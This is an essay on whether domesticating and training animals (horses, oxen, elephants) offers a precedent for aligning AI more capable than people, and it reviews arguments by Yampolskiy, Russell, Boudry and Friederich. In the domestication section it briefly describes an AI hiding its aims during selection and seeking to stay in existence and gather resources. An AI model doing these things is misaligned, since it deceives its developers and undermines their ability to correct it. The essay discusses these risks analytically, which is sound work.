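# Has a less capable mind ever shaped a more capable one? Working animals, home-raised apes and the precedent for aligning smarter AI

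## The claim that no weaker mind has shaped a stronger one

People have kept, trained and bred other animals for thousands of years, and dogs, horses, cattle and elephants do much of what people want from them. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), some writers argue that turning the descendants of wolves into household pets gave people some experience in shaping minds unlike their own, and that AI may be another such mind. The usual objection is that people are cleverer than dogs, so the history of the dog has no bearing on AI systems that may one day be cleverer than people.

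Whether the objection holds depends on four terms that people often use loosely. *Alignment* means getting another agent to pursue what its shaper wants, including when nobody is watching or forcing it. The shaper is whoever or whatever trains, breeds or raises the agent, such as a person, a company or a breeding programme. A dog that leaves the roast alone while the family is out is aligned with the family on that matter. *Control* means getting an agent to do what one wants through restraint, threat, reward or dependence, whatever the agent itself wants. A dog held back from the roast by a short leash is under control, but may still want the roast. *Domestication* is genetic change in a population over generations of living and breeding under human management, as when wolves became dogs. *Taming* accustoms one animal to people during its own life without changing its genes. A hand-reared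 wolf may become tame, but its cubs will start out as wild as any others.

AI researchers make much the same distinction as the one between control and alignment. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, distinguishes capability control from motivational control. Capability control limits what a system can do, using closed environments, off switches and tripwires. Motivational control tries to build a system that does not want to do harm. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control can only be temporary. That leaves motivational control for the long term, which partly explains the interest in domestication, since domestication seems to have changed what animals want.

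Yampolskiy's definition of "control" includes alignment, however, so his denial that people can fully control advanced AI also covers alignment. He illustrates four types of control with a self-driving car. Under "explicit" control, a car told to stop brakes at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under "implicit" control, it pulls over at the first safe spot. Under "aligned" control, it guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under "delegated" control, it stops at the gym without waiting for an order, because it has concluded that the passenger could use a workout.

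### The objection as an argument

Set out in steps, the objection runs:

1. Some writers offer domestication as evidence that people can shape other minds, including AI.
2. Every domesticated species is less intelligent than people.
3. Advanced AI may be more intelligent than people.
4. So the evidence from domestication does not carry over to advanced AI.

Domesticated animals differ from AI in many ways, and most of the differences are irrelevant, so the argument also needs the premise that domestication worked *because* people were more intelligent than the animals. This is surely true in part, since only the breeders can plan across generations. But people also supplied the food, decided which animals bred and often acquired them when they were very young. If those things mainly explain why domestication worked, the difference in intelligence matters less than the objection implies.

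### Who argues from domestication

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued by analogy with selective breeding, and two philosophical versions develop the analogy at length. One is a "domestication approach" to AI in moral philosophy. Its advocates describe the presence of animals in human society as the original alignment problem, which people solved without turning animals into moral agents. A dog can be trained not to bite the postman without grasping why biting is wrong, and it has no part in writing the rules it lives under. On this view, AI agents can likewise acquire moral competence, the ability to fit their behaviour to rules, but they lack moral agency, the ability to question whether a rule is good and change it. The advocates conclude that people should set the rules for AI agents and take responsibility for any damage they do, as a dog's owner does. Society also bars people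 from keeping dangerous animals that they cannot keep safely, and the same could apply to some AI agents.

The domestication argument doesn't answer the objection, because it assumes the point in dispute. Its advocates say domestication is the right model because AI agents lack human-like moral agency and work only within limited domains. The objection is about an AI that could examine its rules and find fault with them, which the argument doesn't cover. An advocate could answer that reasoning and moral agency are different, and that a system might reason far better than people without having moral agency. That may be so, but a system that has no moral reason to keep a rule and is clever enough to get around it seems a poor candidate for domestication.

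*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, uses the analogy more narrowly. It disputes an argument by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, that natural selection will make AI systems selfish and hungry for dominance. Hendrycks relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the traits that made the difference. Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet these conditions too. People killed dogs that attacked them, or kept them from breeding, which favoured meekness, so the traits that selection produces depend on who does the selecting.

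Their test for domestication is control of reproduction. House cats, most of which choose their own mates, are domesticated only in part by this test. AI models pass it easily, because people decide which models to develop and release; GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with its rivals in the wild. (AI models have no genes, so the word applies to them only by analogy.)

Boudry and Friederich promise little on this basis. They warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people have also bred dogs for viciousness, and a weapon is domesticated in their sense as long as its designers control which versions get made. Breeders often worked without understanding the biology, and occasionally produced poisonous crops, including some potatoes. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, a popular summary of the paper, adds that breeding has never completely tamed animals. Dogs still bite,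 and cattle still fight for their lives unless the slaughterer stuns them or kills them instantly.

Boudry and Friederich's largest concession is that a selfish AI with "situational awareness", meaning that it knows what it is and how people train it, would be likely to subvert its own domestication. It could work out the criteria by which people select models, and it would have reason to hide its aims until selection was over. No wolf is known to have feigned tameness in this way. Boudry and Friederich answer that this story presupposes the selfishness that Hendrycks was trying to explain. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but the objection still stands, because unwanted aims could come from somewhere other than natural selection. One possible source, which they set aside as outside their subject, is instrumental convergence. Staying in existence and gathering resources help with almost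 any goal, so a capable system may pursue both regardless of the goal its makers gave it.

### Yampolskiy's claim and the gorilla problem

Yampolskiy states the objection in its most general form in the University of Louisville's *Q&A*, where he says there is "no precedent of lower capability agents indefinitely staying in charge of more capable agents". Others have retold this as a claim about species, but "agents" is much broader and includes employers and employees, or parents and children.

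Yampolskiy's claim is also about staying in charge *indefinitely*, which makes it harder to refute than it looks. Nothing in history has lasted indefinitely, so there is no precedent for more capable agents staying in charge indefinitely either. Without that word, evidence could test the claim, and a single clear case would refute it.

Yampolskiy explained why he expects the pattern to hold in an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). He said people have never managed to make even a safe human being, since employees steal data and spouses cheat. Societies cope, in his view, because people are roughly equal in intelligence, so a group can restrain any one of its members, but this would not work against something vastly smarter. That is a reasonable argument about restraint, but it does not settle whether somebody could have shaped the stronger party's aims beforehand.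 Yampolskiy also sets a standard of success that neither dogs nor people meet. He compares safe superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to a perpetual motion machine, because it would have to run forever without one mistake.

Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* makes a more theoretical argument. It cites a theorem from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby proved that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy reasons that people cannot model a superintelligence, so they cannot regulate one. It is unclear how widely this argument applies, because the theorem describes an ideal regulator, and people get useful results from animals whose minds they model rather badly.

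Yampolskiy also quotes researchers who disagree or only partly agree with him. Everitt and Hutter grant that controlling a more intelligent system may be nearly impossible if the difference is large and the system is trying to escape, but they point out that its designers decide its goals. Baumann, another writer on AI risk, makes a similar point by comparing AI with employees. A company has to accept people as they are, while engineers can design an AI's internal structure at will. Wolf-breeders had no such freedom, and engineers may not have it either, at least with present methods. Boudry and Friederich describe today's deep learning systems as largely opaque to the people who build them, and people who cannot read a system's goals have little basis for saying they chose them.

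Yampolskiy quotes a warning against calling things impossible from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is himself deeply pessimistic. Yudkowsky says that such a claim covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample would disprove it. A missing precedent is not enough to prove the claim, since there was no precedent for getting useful energy from a nuclear reactor before the first one was built.

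Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, presents the other well-known form of the objection in *If We Succeed* (2022). He reasons that intelligence gives people power over other species, that people will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and that people therefore face the problem of keeping power, forever, over entities far more powerful than themselves. By power he means the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible* he called this the gorilla problem. As Boudry and Friederich retell it, the gorilla's fate now depends entirely on humans, a close relative from which it split some ten million years ago, and its greater strength does not help it. As a possible solution, Russell proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them.

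Gorillas are limited evidence that a weaker mind cannot shape a stronger one, because they never tried to train, breed or raise human beings. They had no say in human aims, whereas an AI developer has at least some say in an AI's aims. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) raises a different doubt. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled the fate of mice. Perhaps intelligence is not the best explanation of the human position, even counting accumulated culture and technology. This is only mildly comforting because, as the paper also points out, AI systems could form groups and build technology too.

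### Three claims under one phrase

People who say that there is "no precedent" may mean any of these:

- No domesticated species is more intelligent than people.
- No weaker party has ever directed a stronger one.
- No weaker party has ever shaped the aims of a stronger one.

The claim about domesticated species is true on any ordinary meaning of intelligence. But people are the most intelligent species on the planet, so they could only have domesticated less intelligent ones. The lack of a counterexample is therefore weak evidence that one is impossible.

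The claim that no weaker mind has directed a stronger one is false unless "weaker" means something quite specific. A child can lead a horse, and a client instructs a lawyer who knows far more law. In an example the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton uses, a baby gets its mother to do what it needs. But the child can rely on a halter, the client on a fee and the baby on affection, and the halter and the fee may leave the other party's aims unchanged.

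The remaining claim, about aims, bears most directly on alignment and is the hardest to check. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks the reader to suppose that ants had set human beings' aims, though he admits that real ants could not do this. In one story, people build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters with deep satisfaction, but when an epidemic strikes they have no idea what to do, because serving the ants never led them to study disease. In another, people breed anteaters on enormous farms for the pleasure of killing them beside the colonies. In a third, people understand the fungus that is destroying the ants but may only give advice, which the ants cannot follow. Conitzer's worry is separate from Yampolskiy's, because he grants that the weaker mind has shaped the stronger one and doubts that it would have known which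 aims to choose.

A teacher may shape a pupil who later overtakes the teacher. This could be a precedent for an AI that people train while it is still weak and that grows more capable afterwards, but it is not one for shaping a mind that is superior from the start.

### More capable at what

Words like "weaker" and "more capable" suggest a single scale, and Russell warns against using one for AI. He writes that a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan at all, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember. He therefore doesn't expect a single moment when AI "exceeds human intelligence".

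A capability gap between an animal and a person is always a gap in one or more of four abilities: strength, perception, specialised judgement and general reasoning. Each party can be ahead in something. An ox is stronger than its driver, and a dog can smell things that no person can. Specialised judgement is skill at one sort of decision, such as a chess program's choice of move. General reasoning is the ability to make sense of a new situation, work out what the other agents in it are trying to do, and plan several steps ahead.

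The objection is about general reasoning. Yampolskiy's paper includes the quotation "humans control tigers not because we're stronger, but because we're smarter". If this is right, examples of humans directing powerful animals don't answer the objection, because the humans were still the better reasoners in every case. An animal case helps only to the extent that the arrangement depended on something other than the humans' better reasoning.

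Anyone who offers a case as a precedent should therefore answer four questions. Which party is superior, and in what? What does the control or alignment depend on? How does it fail? Would it still work if the other party understood it and could plan around it?

A zoo tiger is far stronger than its keeper, but the keeper is better at reasoning. The keeper controls the tiger with bars and a locked gate, and this control fails when somebody forgets the lock. It would not last long against a tiger that understood locks and had noticed when the keepers change shifts. A sheepdog that enjoys herding is a more hopeful case. If the dog somehow learned why the shepherd wants the sheep moved, it would presumably go on enjoying the work. It is much harder to say whether a dog clever enough to learn that would also begin to want other things.

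## How people steer horses and oxen that outweigh them

Working horses and oxen are so much stronger than people that nobody could direct them by force alone. In *Pulling strength, muscular fatigue, and prediction of maximum endurance time* (2018), Yi, Li and colleagues asked sixteen healthy young adults in China to pull a handle with both hands as hard as they could for a few seconds. The men averaged 304 newtons and the women 279. A newton is roughly the weight of a small apple. The volunteers were slight, so a burly farmer would pull harder, but still with far less force than an ox.

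In *Estimating Ox-Drawn Implement Draft*, a guide for ox drivers, Harrigan, Roosenberg and colleagues (2025) estimate that a fit ox can pull 10–12% of its body weight all day. A pair they measured dragging an oak log through snow exerted about twice that effort. Horses can pull much harder over short distances. Time magazine reported an early test at the Iowa State Fair in which two Percherons, Cap and King, together pulled with a force of 2,300 pounds. According to Small Farmer's Journal's *Collar Hames and Harness Fitting*, three pairs of horses tied for a world record of 4,100 pounds in Michigan in 1943. The figures per animal below are half of each pair's weight or pull.

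| | Body weight | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| Young man, for a few seconds | 61 kg | 304 N |
| Ox, all day | 870 kg | 860–1,030 N |
| Ox, dragging a log through snow | 870 kg | 1,900 N |
| Percheron at the Iowa State Fair | 820 kg | 5,100 N |
| Horse in a 1943 record pair | 680 kg or more | 9,100 N |

Most of the difference comes from size. The men pulled about half their own weight, and Cap and King pulled about five-eighths of theirs.

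Riders slow horses down with very little force. In *Straight from the horse's mouth*, a doctoral thesis on reins and horse behaviour, Eisersiö (2023) found that a rein signal added less than 10 newtons of pull to each rein, about the weight of a litre of water. That is too little to hold a horse back, but it works because the horse has learned how to respond to it.

### Pressure and release

Reinforcement is any consequence that makes a behaviour more frequent. Positive reinforcement gives the animal something it wants, such as food or a scratch, when it does the right thing. Negative reinforcement removes something unpleasant at the moment the animal does the right thing. People often confuse negative reinforcement with punishment, which makes a behaviour *less* frequent. McLean and Christensen (2017), in *The application of learning theory in horse training*, want to replace "positive"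 and "negative" with "addition" and "subtraction", because riders hear the current terms as "good" and "bad".

Most horse training is negative reinforcement, which riders know as pressure and release. Teaching a horse to stop goes roughly like this:

1. The rider puts a light tension on both reins.
2. The horse does not know what this means and walks on, so the rider gradually increases the tension. The horse may raise its head, open its mouth or pull.
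3. As soon as the horse slows down, the rider releases the tension. Once the horse slows reliably, the rider waits for a full halt before releasing.
4. The rider repeats this, always starting with the light tension. The horse learns that light tension comes before stronger tension, and begins to stop at the light one.
5. The rider shifts their weight in the saddle just before using the reins. In time the horse stops at the shift of weight alone.

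The first three steps are operant conditioning, in which an animal learns from the consequences of what it does. The last two add classical conditioning, in which it learns that one event predicts another. The horse learns which attempt was right from the release. The pull only gives it a reason to try something, although beginners tend to think the horse learns from the pull.

Eisersiö tested the method on twenty riding-school horses, teaching them to step backwards. The handler stood beside the horse, tightened the reins gradually, and let go completely when the first front hoof left the ground. Each horse did this eight times with a bit and eight times with a soft halter, in random order. For horses that began with the bit, the median peak tension on the two reins together fell from 35 newtons at the first attempt to 17 at the eighth, and the median delay fell from 6 seconds to 2.6. By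 the end of the second set, the medians had fallen to 10 newtons and 1.6 seconds. In 18% of trials, the horse started to back up while the handler was still picking up the reins.

The results were weaker with riders in the saddle. Nine riders brought eight horses from trot to walk, 568 times in all. Peak rein tension fell by only 10% over eight attempts, and the horses responded no faster. The riders typically held about 46 newtons on the two reins before they signalled and about 61 while signalling, and they still held 37 at release. A partial release probably teaches a horse less than a complete one. These horses had also known the signal for years, so they had less to learn.

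Positive reinforcement plays a smaller part, and riders often use it badly. McLean and Christensen note that "good boy" means nothing to a horse until the rider has paired it with something the horse values, and that horses find a scratch on the withers (the ridge between the shoulder blades) more rewarding than the usual slap on the neck. They also doubt that food rewards alone would produce a reliable stop in an emergency. A frightened horse may ignore food, whereas a rider can keep increasing rein pressure. They acknowledge that nobody has properly compared food rewards with rein pressure in frightening situations.

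Both kinds of reinforcement are control in the sense defined earlier, because the horse stops to end something unpleasant or to get something it wants, and need not care about stopping for its own sake.

### When the release comes late or never

If the pressure continues whatever the horse does, the horse either keeps looking for a way out or habituates, meaning it gradually stops responding. Riders then complain that the horse has a "heavy mouth" or "lazy sides", usually without realising that they caused it. McLean and Christensen warn that, at worst, the horse may fall into learned helplessness and give up trying to change what happens to it, which can be mistaken for good behaviour.

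A horse that keeps looking for a way to escape pressure may bolt, buck, rear or shy. Researchers call these responses conflict behaviour, because the horse has competing motives or has received contradictory signals. Eisersiö recorded milder versions, in which rein tension fell from 19 newtons to 11 when horses opened their mouths against the bit, and from 11 to 5 when they bit on it. The horses had learned to get the reward, less pressure, without doing what the handler wanted. Riders commonly respond by tightening the noseband, the strap around the horse's nose and jaw. This stops the horse from gaping but leaves the pressure on its mouth, and the rider loses a useful sign that something is wrong.

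Riders also seem to pull harder than horses like. In earlier studies that Eisersiö reviews, average tension per rein was 5–15 newtons at a walk, 6–22 at a trot and 16–27 at a canter, with peaks of 50–100. When researchers fitted unridden horses with fixed reins, which let the horses choose how hard to lean on the bit, the tension never exceeded 7.5 newtons per rein. Riders sometimes mistime the release as well. In Eisersiö's ridden trials, they released the tension before the horse changed pace 19% of the time and after it 11%, and early releases were associated with slower responses.

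Horses and oxen can train people by the same means. If a horse kicks at the farrier and the farrier backs away, the horse learns that kicking makes the farrier go away. Conroy (1995), an experienced teamster (ox driver) at the University of New Hampshire, wrote *Advanced Training Techniques for Oxen* for Tillers International, a Michigan organisation that teaches people to work with draft animals. He describes teams that misbehave until the exasperated teamster unyokes them and returns them to pasture, which is what they wanted. He advises varying the route and the place of unyoking so that the oxen never learn when the day's work is about to end.

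### Bits, halters and nose rings

A bit is a bar, usually metal, that lies across the horse's tongue in the gap between the front teeth and the cheek teeth. When the rider tightens the reins, the bit pinches the tongue against the lower jaw. For the same pull, a thin bit puts more pressure on the tongue than a thick one because the force is spread over a smaller area, and sharp edges or a pointed joint increase the pressure further. A halter goes around the head and presses mainly on the nose. A nose ring passes through the soft partition between the nostrils of an ox or bull, and even a light tug on it hurts. People have used bits for about as long as they have kept horses, and Eisersiö cites signs of bit wear on horse teeth from around 4000 BC.

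All three tools let a weak person cause a strong animal discomfort. Eisersiö's comparison suggests that this only partly explains why so little force is enough, though it is the usual explanation. Her horses learned as well with the soft halter as with the bit, and needed the same 10 newtons by the end. The bit had a small advantage when the horse did nothing but back up, with the horse responding about half a second sooner and at about 5 newtons less. But the bit also provoked far more gaping and head-tossing. So for a calm horse in a stable aisle, training mostly explains why light pressure was enough. All of these horses had been ridden for at least a year, though, and pressure on sensitive tissue may well matter more with an untrained or panicking animal.

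Conroy treats halters, ropes and nose rings as equipment for early training. Many teamsters keep them on while the animals might still run, but a fully trained team of oxen needs none of them.

### Fear and injuries

Horses survive in the wild by running from anything that might be a predator, and they are easily frightened by things that are unfamiliar, sudden or fast-approaching. Much of their training therefore gets them used to saddles, traffic, flapping plastic and people on their backs. In systematic desensitisation, the trainer presents a weak version of the frightening thing, waits until the horse is calm, and only then presents a slightly stronger one. Police forces use this method to prepare horses for smoke, flags and advancing crowds. McLean and Christensen also describe "approach conditioning", which uses the horse's curiosity. Someone drives a tractor slowly away while the rider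 follows on the horse. The rider halts the horse before it gets frightened, then lets it catch up, until it is close to the machine it used to fear.

A cruder method, called flooding, is to restrain the horse in front of the frightening thing until it stops struggling. If the trainer gives up too soon, the horse learns that struggling works, but continuing until it stops may just make it helpless.

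With every other method on their list, the trainer has to predict what will frighten the horse and plan a sequence of exposures, and no horse can do the same to its trainer. But the trainer cannot anticipate everything, and a terrified horse may not respond at all to the light cues that work well when it is calm. McLean and Christensen identify fear reactions as the most common cause of accidents with horses.

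One estimate, cited to a 2007 paper by Ceroni, is that a serious injury occurs once in every 350 hours of contact with horses, twenty times the rate for motorcycling. The estimate is cited without saying which riders or handlers it covers or what counts as "serious". It cannot be true of everyone who works with horses, because a groom who spent forty hours a week with them would suffer about six serious injuries a year. It may describe a riskier group or use a broad definition of injury, and without knowing the source population, readers can't use it to judge anybody's risk well. Horses do injure many people, however. *The Contribution of Equitation Science to Minimising Horse-Related Risks to Humans* (Starling, McLean and McGreevy, 2016) also describes riding as more dangerous than motorcycling, with most injuries to the head, trunk, spine and wrists.

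Equitation science, which uses research on learning and natural behaviour to study horse training and riding, attributes dangerous behaviour mainly to flight, confusion and frustration. A fleeing horse may run into people without seeming to notice them, and a cornered one may charge, strike or bite. Confusion comes from unclear signals or from pressure that the horse cannot work out how to escape. Frustration can turn into aggression when confinement or inconsistent training blocks what the horse wants to do. Starling and colleagues discourage punishment, which frightens the horse further. They also think it is a mistake for riders to treat fear or confusion as deliberate disobedience.

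This account is plausible and fits what researchers know about learning in other animals. But Starling and colleagues acknowledge that their principles have rarely been tested in isolation. Most training methods already contain some of the principles, and they think it is hard to justify asking riders to give up practices that may be keeping them safe. So nobody can say how many injuries better training would prevent.

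In these accidents, the rider loses control because the horse is too frightened or confused to respond as usual. They can happen without the horse working out how the rider controls it.

### Training cattle while they are small

Cattle can also feel pressure without anyone touching them. Each animal has a flight zone, the area within which an approaching person makes it move away. It tends to stop when the person steps back out. The direction it moves depends on its *point of balance*, near the shoulder. A person behind that point drives the animal forward, and a person in front of it makes the animal stop or turn back. So to get a young ox to walk on, Conroy advises the trainer to stand at its left side and move back a few inches if it hesitates.

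The size of the zone varies with experience. Some wild cattle run as soon as they detect a person, while a good working ox lets its teamster walk up to it anywhere, in or out of the yoke.

The yoke is a wooden beam across the necks of two oxen, which pull the load by pushing against it. It also lets each ox restrain the other. Teamsters often yoke an untrained ox to a larger, experienced one that is calm, knows the commands and is heavy enough to hold its partner back.

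New England teamsters teach five basic commands: "get up", "whoa", "gee" (turn right), "haw" (turn left) and "back". They walk on the left of the team with a whip or goad, which they use mostly as a pointer. To start the oxen, the teamster says "get up", raises the whip, and only then touches them on the rump. To stop them, the teamster says "whoa", lowers the whip in front of them and touches the nose or knees. As with the reins, the mild signal always comes first, so the animals learn to act before the touch, and a good team eventually works by voice. Cattle also watch their drivers closely, and Conroy has seen mute teamsters drive very large teams in pulling contests.

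Oxen don't always learn what the teamster intends. If a teamster shouts "back up" and then hits the oxen on the head for not backing, the animals may learn to shake their heads at the command. Some badly trained teams never learn to back up to those words.

Conroy's main advice is to begin with calves, which he says adapt easily to working for people. As a boy with very little knowledge, he made his first team from two calves that people had fed by hand since birth, and he says it was the best he ever trained. Teamsters can yoke calves at a week old, and Conroy has seen month-old pairs that already responded well to commands. At a few weeks they can pull a light sled, or an old tyre with some rocks in it. He says adult cattle resist the work, so for them he recommends a strong corral, a narrow chute and a headgate that locks around the neck, followed by ropes or nose rings, and then perhaps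 an experienced ox or several helpers.

His explanation is that an ox that has never broken loose does not know that it could. His own first pair "never knew running away was even possible". He quotes another ox trainer, Murray Brown, who warns that the animals are several times heavier and stronger than their trainer and must not find this out until they are docile. An escape during training is a disaster because the animal remembers it, and running away soon becomes a hard habit to break.

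Many teamsters have reported the difference between calves and adults, but its cause is less certain. Unhandled adult cattle are more afraid of people and have years of habits to unlearn, so they might resist even if they had no idea of their own strength. Conroy relies on his own experience and that of other teamsters, who have not tried to separate these causes. He also says that some wild adults become excellent workers, so early training helps greatly but is not necessary.

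Teamsters also choose their animals. Oxen are usually castrated males, and teamsters who compete in contests in the northeastern United States often discard several before finding two that work well together. The pairs seen at fairs are therefore obedient partly because of training and partly because teamsters have already removed the difficult animals.

Conroy describes all this as establishing "dominance", like a large bull's over a herd of cows. Starling and colleagues are wary of such language, at least for horses, because "respect" may mean very little to the horse, however much it matters to the trainer. A calf that has pulled against a strong rope and failed may have learned only that pulling is useless. Both views lead to much the same practical advice, which is to avoid starting a struggle that the animal might win.

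### How much depends on human intelligence

People make up for their weakness by using tools, starting training early, and knowing how the animals learn, all of which depend on general reasoning. Somebody had to design the yoke, foresee that a calf would become a very large ox, and work out that releasing pressure on the reins teaches more than pulling them. Conroy writes that people are far more intelligent than oxen, but that those who do not prepare properly still lose to them. So this case does little to answer the objection.

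However, a rider in the saddle uses very little of this intelligence. A ten-year-old at a riding school did not train the pony or invent the bridle, and may not know why the training or the bridle works. McLean and Christensen note that people trained horses for more than four thousand years before anyone studied animal learning scientifically. Even now, riders and trainers have a limited grasp of learning theory, particularly negative reinforcement, according to research that Eisersiö cites. They rely on techniques that other people worked out and passed on. If the person in charge doesn't need to out-think the animal from moment to moment, perhaps a less intelligent controller with good methods could manage a more intelligent mind.

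Inherited technique seems to help people control horses and oxen, but this depends on the animals not learning about the methods. Cattle do pick up habits from one another, but horses and oxen have no tradition of defeating reins and yokes that their young could inherit and improve. Each foal starts more or less from the beginning, while its rider can draw on thousands of years of other people's experiments. Inherited technique would be much less useful against an opponent that could study it too.

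Many of these arrangements would fail quickly if the animals understood them. An ox that learned either that it is stronger than its driver or that misbehaviour ends the working day would become much harder to manage, and learning either does not take anything like human intelligence. A horse that understood that the reins could not physically hold it could decide whether the discomfort of the bit was worth putting up with. Some animals would presumably keep working anyway, because the work is tolerable and the person brings the food.

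Well-trained oxen are the best evidence that people control these animals by more than restraint. They come when called, and some will walk beside their teamster without a yoke or halter. Conroy thinks cattle learn to trust people who treat them fairly. But he also says that cattle, unlike some other domestic animals, do not look forward to work, and that the teamster has to make them do it. He trains his oxen to stand still while he walks out of sight, but he advises anyone who tries this to keep watching them.

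## How mahouts train and handle Asian elephants

A bull Asian elephant weighs three to six tonnes, several times as much as an ox, yet its mahout, or handler, can sit on its neck and steer it with their toes. The mahout also feeds and bathes the elephant, and traditionally works with the same animal for years. About 15,000 Asian elephants, between a quarter and a third of the species, live in captivity in Asia. They haul timber, patrol forests, carry tourists and appear in temple ceremonies.

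Elephants are also unusually intelligent. According to research cited in *Handler familiarity helps to improve working performance during novel situations* (Liehrmann, Crawley et al., 2021), they can compare quantities, show signs of self-awareness, and tell people they know from strangers by sight and smell. Mahouts are far better at general reasoning, so the example of elephants does not refute the objection. But elephants seem to understand some of the ways people control them, and mahouts have had to deal with the results.

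### Tame, but not domesticated

People have kept elephants for about 4,000 years without domesticating them. In *Elephant Care and Management*, an Indian government guide for handlers, Nigam and Pandey (2025) stress that even elephants born in captivity are not domesticated. Boudry and Friederich's test for domestication is whether humans control reproduction, and elephants hardly meet it. Mahouts in forest camps turn their elephants loose at night, and the cows mate mostly with wild bulls.

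Selective breeding would also be very slow. A cow matures at 10 to 12 and is pregnant for up to 22 months, so each generation would take about twelve years or more, and she typically has only two to four calves. Catching elephants was presumably easier than breeding them. *Elephant Training in Karnataka* (Vadgama, 2025) lists 25 elephants at the Sakrebyle camp in southern India, 15 of which came from the wild. The mother of another, Hemavati, was already pregnant when the forest department caught her for raiding crops, so this calf was born in the camp but had a wild father.

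A mahout therefore lacks the head start that a dog's trainer gets from generations of breeding for tameness.

### From capture to the first rider

The forest department in Karnataka now captures elephants mainly because they have damaged crops or killed people. At the camp, four or five trained elephants, called kumkis, push a captured elephant into a kraal, a pen of logs about five metres square with posts 3.5 metres high. The elephant stays there alone for up to three months.

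For the first few days the elephant tries hard to break out. Handlers tie its neck and legs, shout, and beat the ground with sticks. Sometimes they jab it with blunt sticks, hard enough to wound it. As Vadgama describes it, the elephant eventually "broke down and slowly adjusted". The trainer then begins to call the elephant gently, clean the kraal and bring food, including rice, grass, coconuts and unrefined sugar.

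After a month or two, the elephant goes out for two or three hours a day, surrounded by kumkis. By about three months, its mahout can feed it by hand. Meanwhile, 12 to 15 people spend an hour a day for 30 days shouting and lighting firecrackers around the kraal to get the elephant used to crowds. This is close to flooding, the cruder way of getting a horse used to something frightening.

Calves born in the camps start training at age two. Mahouts chain the mother to a tree and use two or three adult elephants to block the calf's view of her. Ten to twenty people then drag the calf away by ropes around its neck and feet, and mother and calf eat poorly for the next two or three days. The calf spends 15 to 20 days loosely tied in a larger pen while a mahout repeats commands such as *beth* (sit) and *maar* (walk) until it responds correctly. He sometimes rewards a correct response with a banana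 or some coconut. He shouts when the calf gets a command wrong, and he also uses a stick to control it. After about three weeks, the calf can forage with its mother again from noon until morning, but daily lessons continue for another six months.

An elephant starts training for riding at about age ten. It first learns to stand still for three or four hours under a load of about 180 kg. One person then rides it around the camp for twenty minutes, and mahouts gradually add passengers until it carries four. It may later patrol the forest, carry tourists, kick footballs for an audience or help move troublesome wild elephants.

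Vadgama reports an average training time of 17.4 months for wild-caught elephants and 10.4 months for captive-born ones. The second figure looks too high, since the times listed for six captive-born elephants average less than eight months. By either figure, the captive-born elephants learned faster, but it is hard to say whether this was more because they were young or because they already knew the mahout who looked after their mothers.

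In Myanmar, the state-owned Myanma Timber Enterprise leaves calves with their mothers until they are four or five. *Asian elephant calf physiology and mahout perspectives during taming in Myanmar* (Crawley, Nandar and colleagues, 2024) describes the taming of 41 of these calves. On the first day, camp staff give the calf a mild sedative, lead its mother away, and restrain it with ropes and a band around the chest. They gradually remove the ropes and band over the next week or so. About five times a day, a group of mahouts surround the calf and rub it all over while singing to it, for about 45 minutes each time. The calf also goes for daily walks with kumkis (trained elephants) and practises carrying a mahout.

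Blood and dung samples indicated that the calves found taming stressful. Cortisol, a stress hormone, was highest on the first day and had typically fallen by two-thirds by day nine. Creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle, typically rose almost sevenfold, probably because the calves fought the ropes. Most measures settled within seven to ten days, but the balance of white blood cells took one to two months to settle. That balance also shifted in seven kumkis at the same camps, so heat or something else in the surroundings may have contributed. In older records from the same population, deaths rose by more than half around the age of taming, although mortality has since fallen.

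### Taming with less force

Traditional taming could be much rougher than this. In the preface to *Hasthisiksha*, a training manual by Andrew McLean (2014), Vivek Menon, head of the Wildlife Trust of India, writes that trainers beat, tied and starved an elephant until it responded. McLean, the horse trainer whose work with Christensen came up earlier, adapts pressure and release to elephant calves in the manual.

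To teach a calf to step back, the trainer gives a voice command and then presses with the fingers where the shoulder meets the chest. As soon as the calf steps back, the trainer lets go, says "athe athe" to show approval, strokes its head and puts food in its mouth. The food goes in the mouth because a calf that takes food with its trunk learns to search people for snacks. Trainers teach this lesson first because they can use it later if the calf tries to shake off a rider, since a calf cannot easily shake and step back at the same time.

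When the calf is ready for a mahout, an assistant on the ground at first gives the signals it already knows while the mahout just sits on it. The mahout then starts giving a new signal just before each familiar one. Heels drawn back against the shoulders mean "back", toes pressed on both earlobes mean "forward", and pressure on the left earlobe alone means "turn right". As the calf learns, the assistant does less and stands further away.

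McLean says that a mahout who trains a calf aged three to five for twenty minutes a day can ride it freely within ten days, if it has learned the groundwork. He developed the method in workshops in Nepal, Assam and Kerala, which provide weaker evidence than a trial comparing it with traditional taming would. The manual warns that some of its procedures may not suit wild-caught elephants, especially older ones. The method combines rewards with pressure, which the trainer increases, with a stick if necessary, until the calf responds.

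Trainers in Nepal have tried rewards alone for a narrower purpose. They used food, and a signal that the elephants had learned to associate with food, to train five females to cooperate in a trunk wash, a procedure for collecting samples to test for tuberculosis. The four juveniles learned it within 35 sessions averaging 12 minutes, about seven hours in total, but the one adult did not. The elephants' average success rate rose from 39% to 89%. Mahouts had already trained all five in the traditional way, so this shows only that rewards can teach a new task to an elephant that is already tame.

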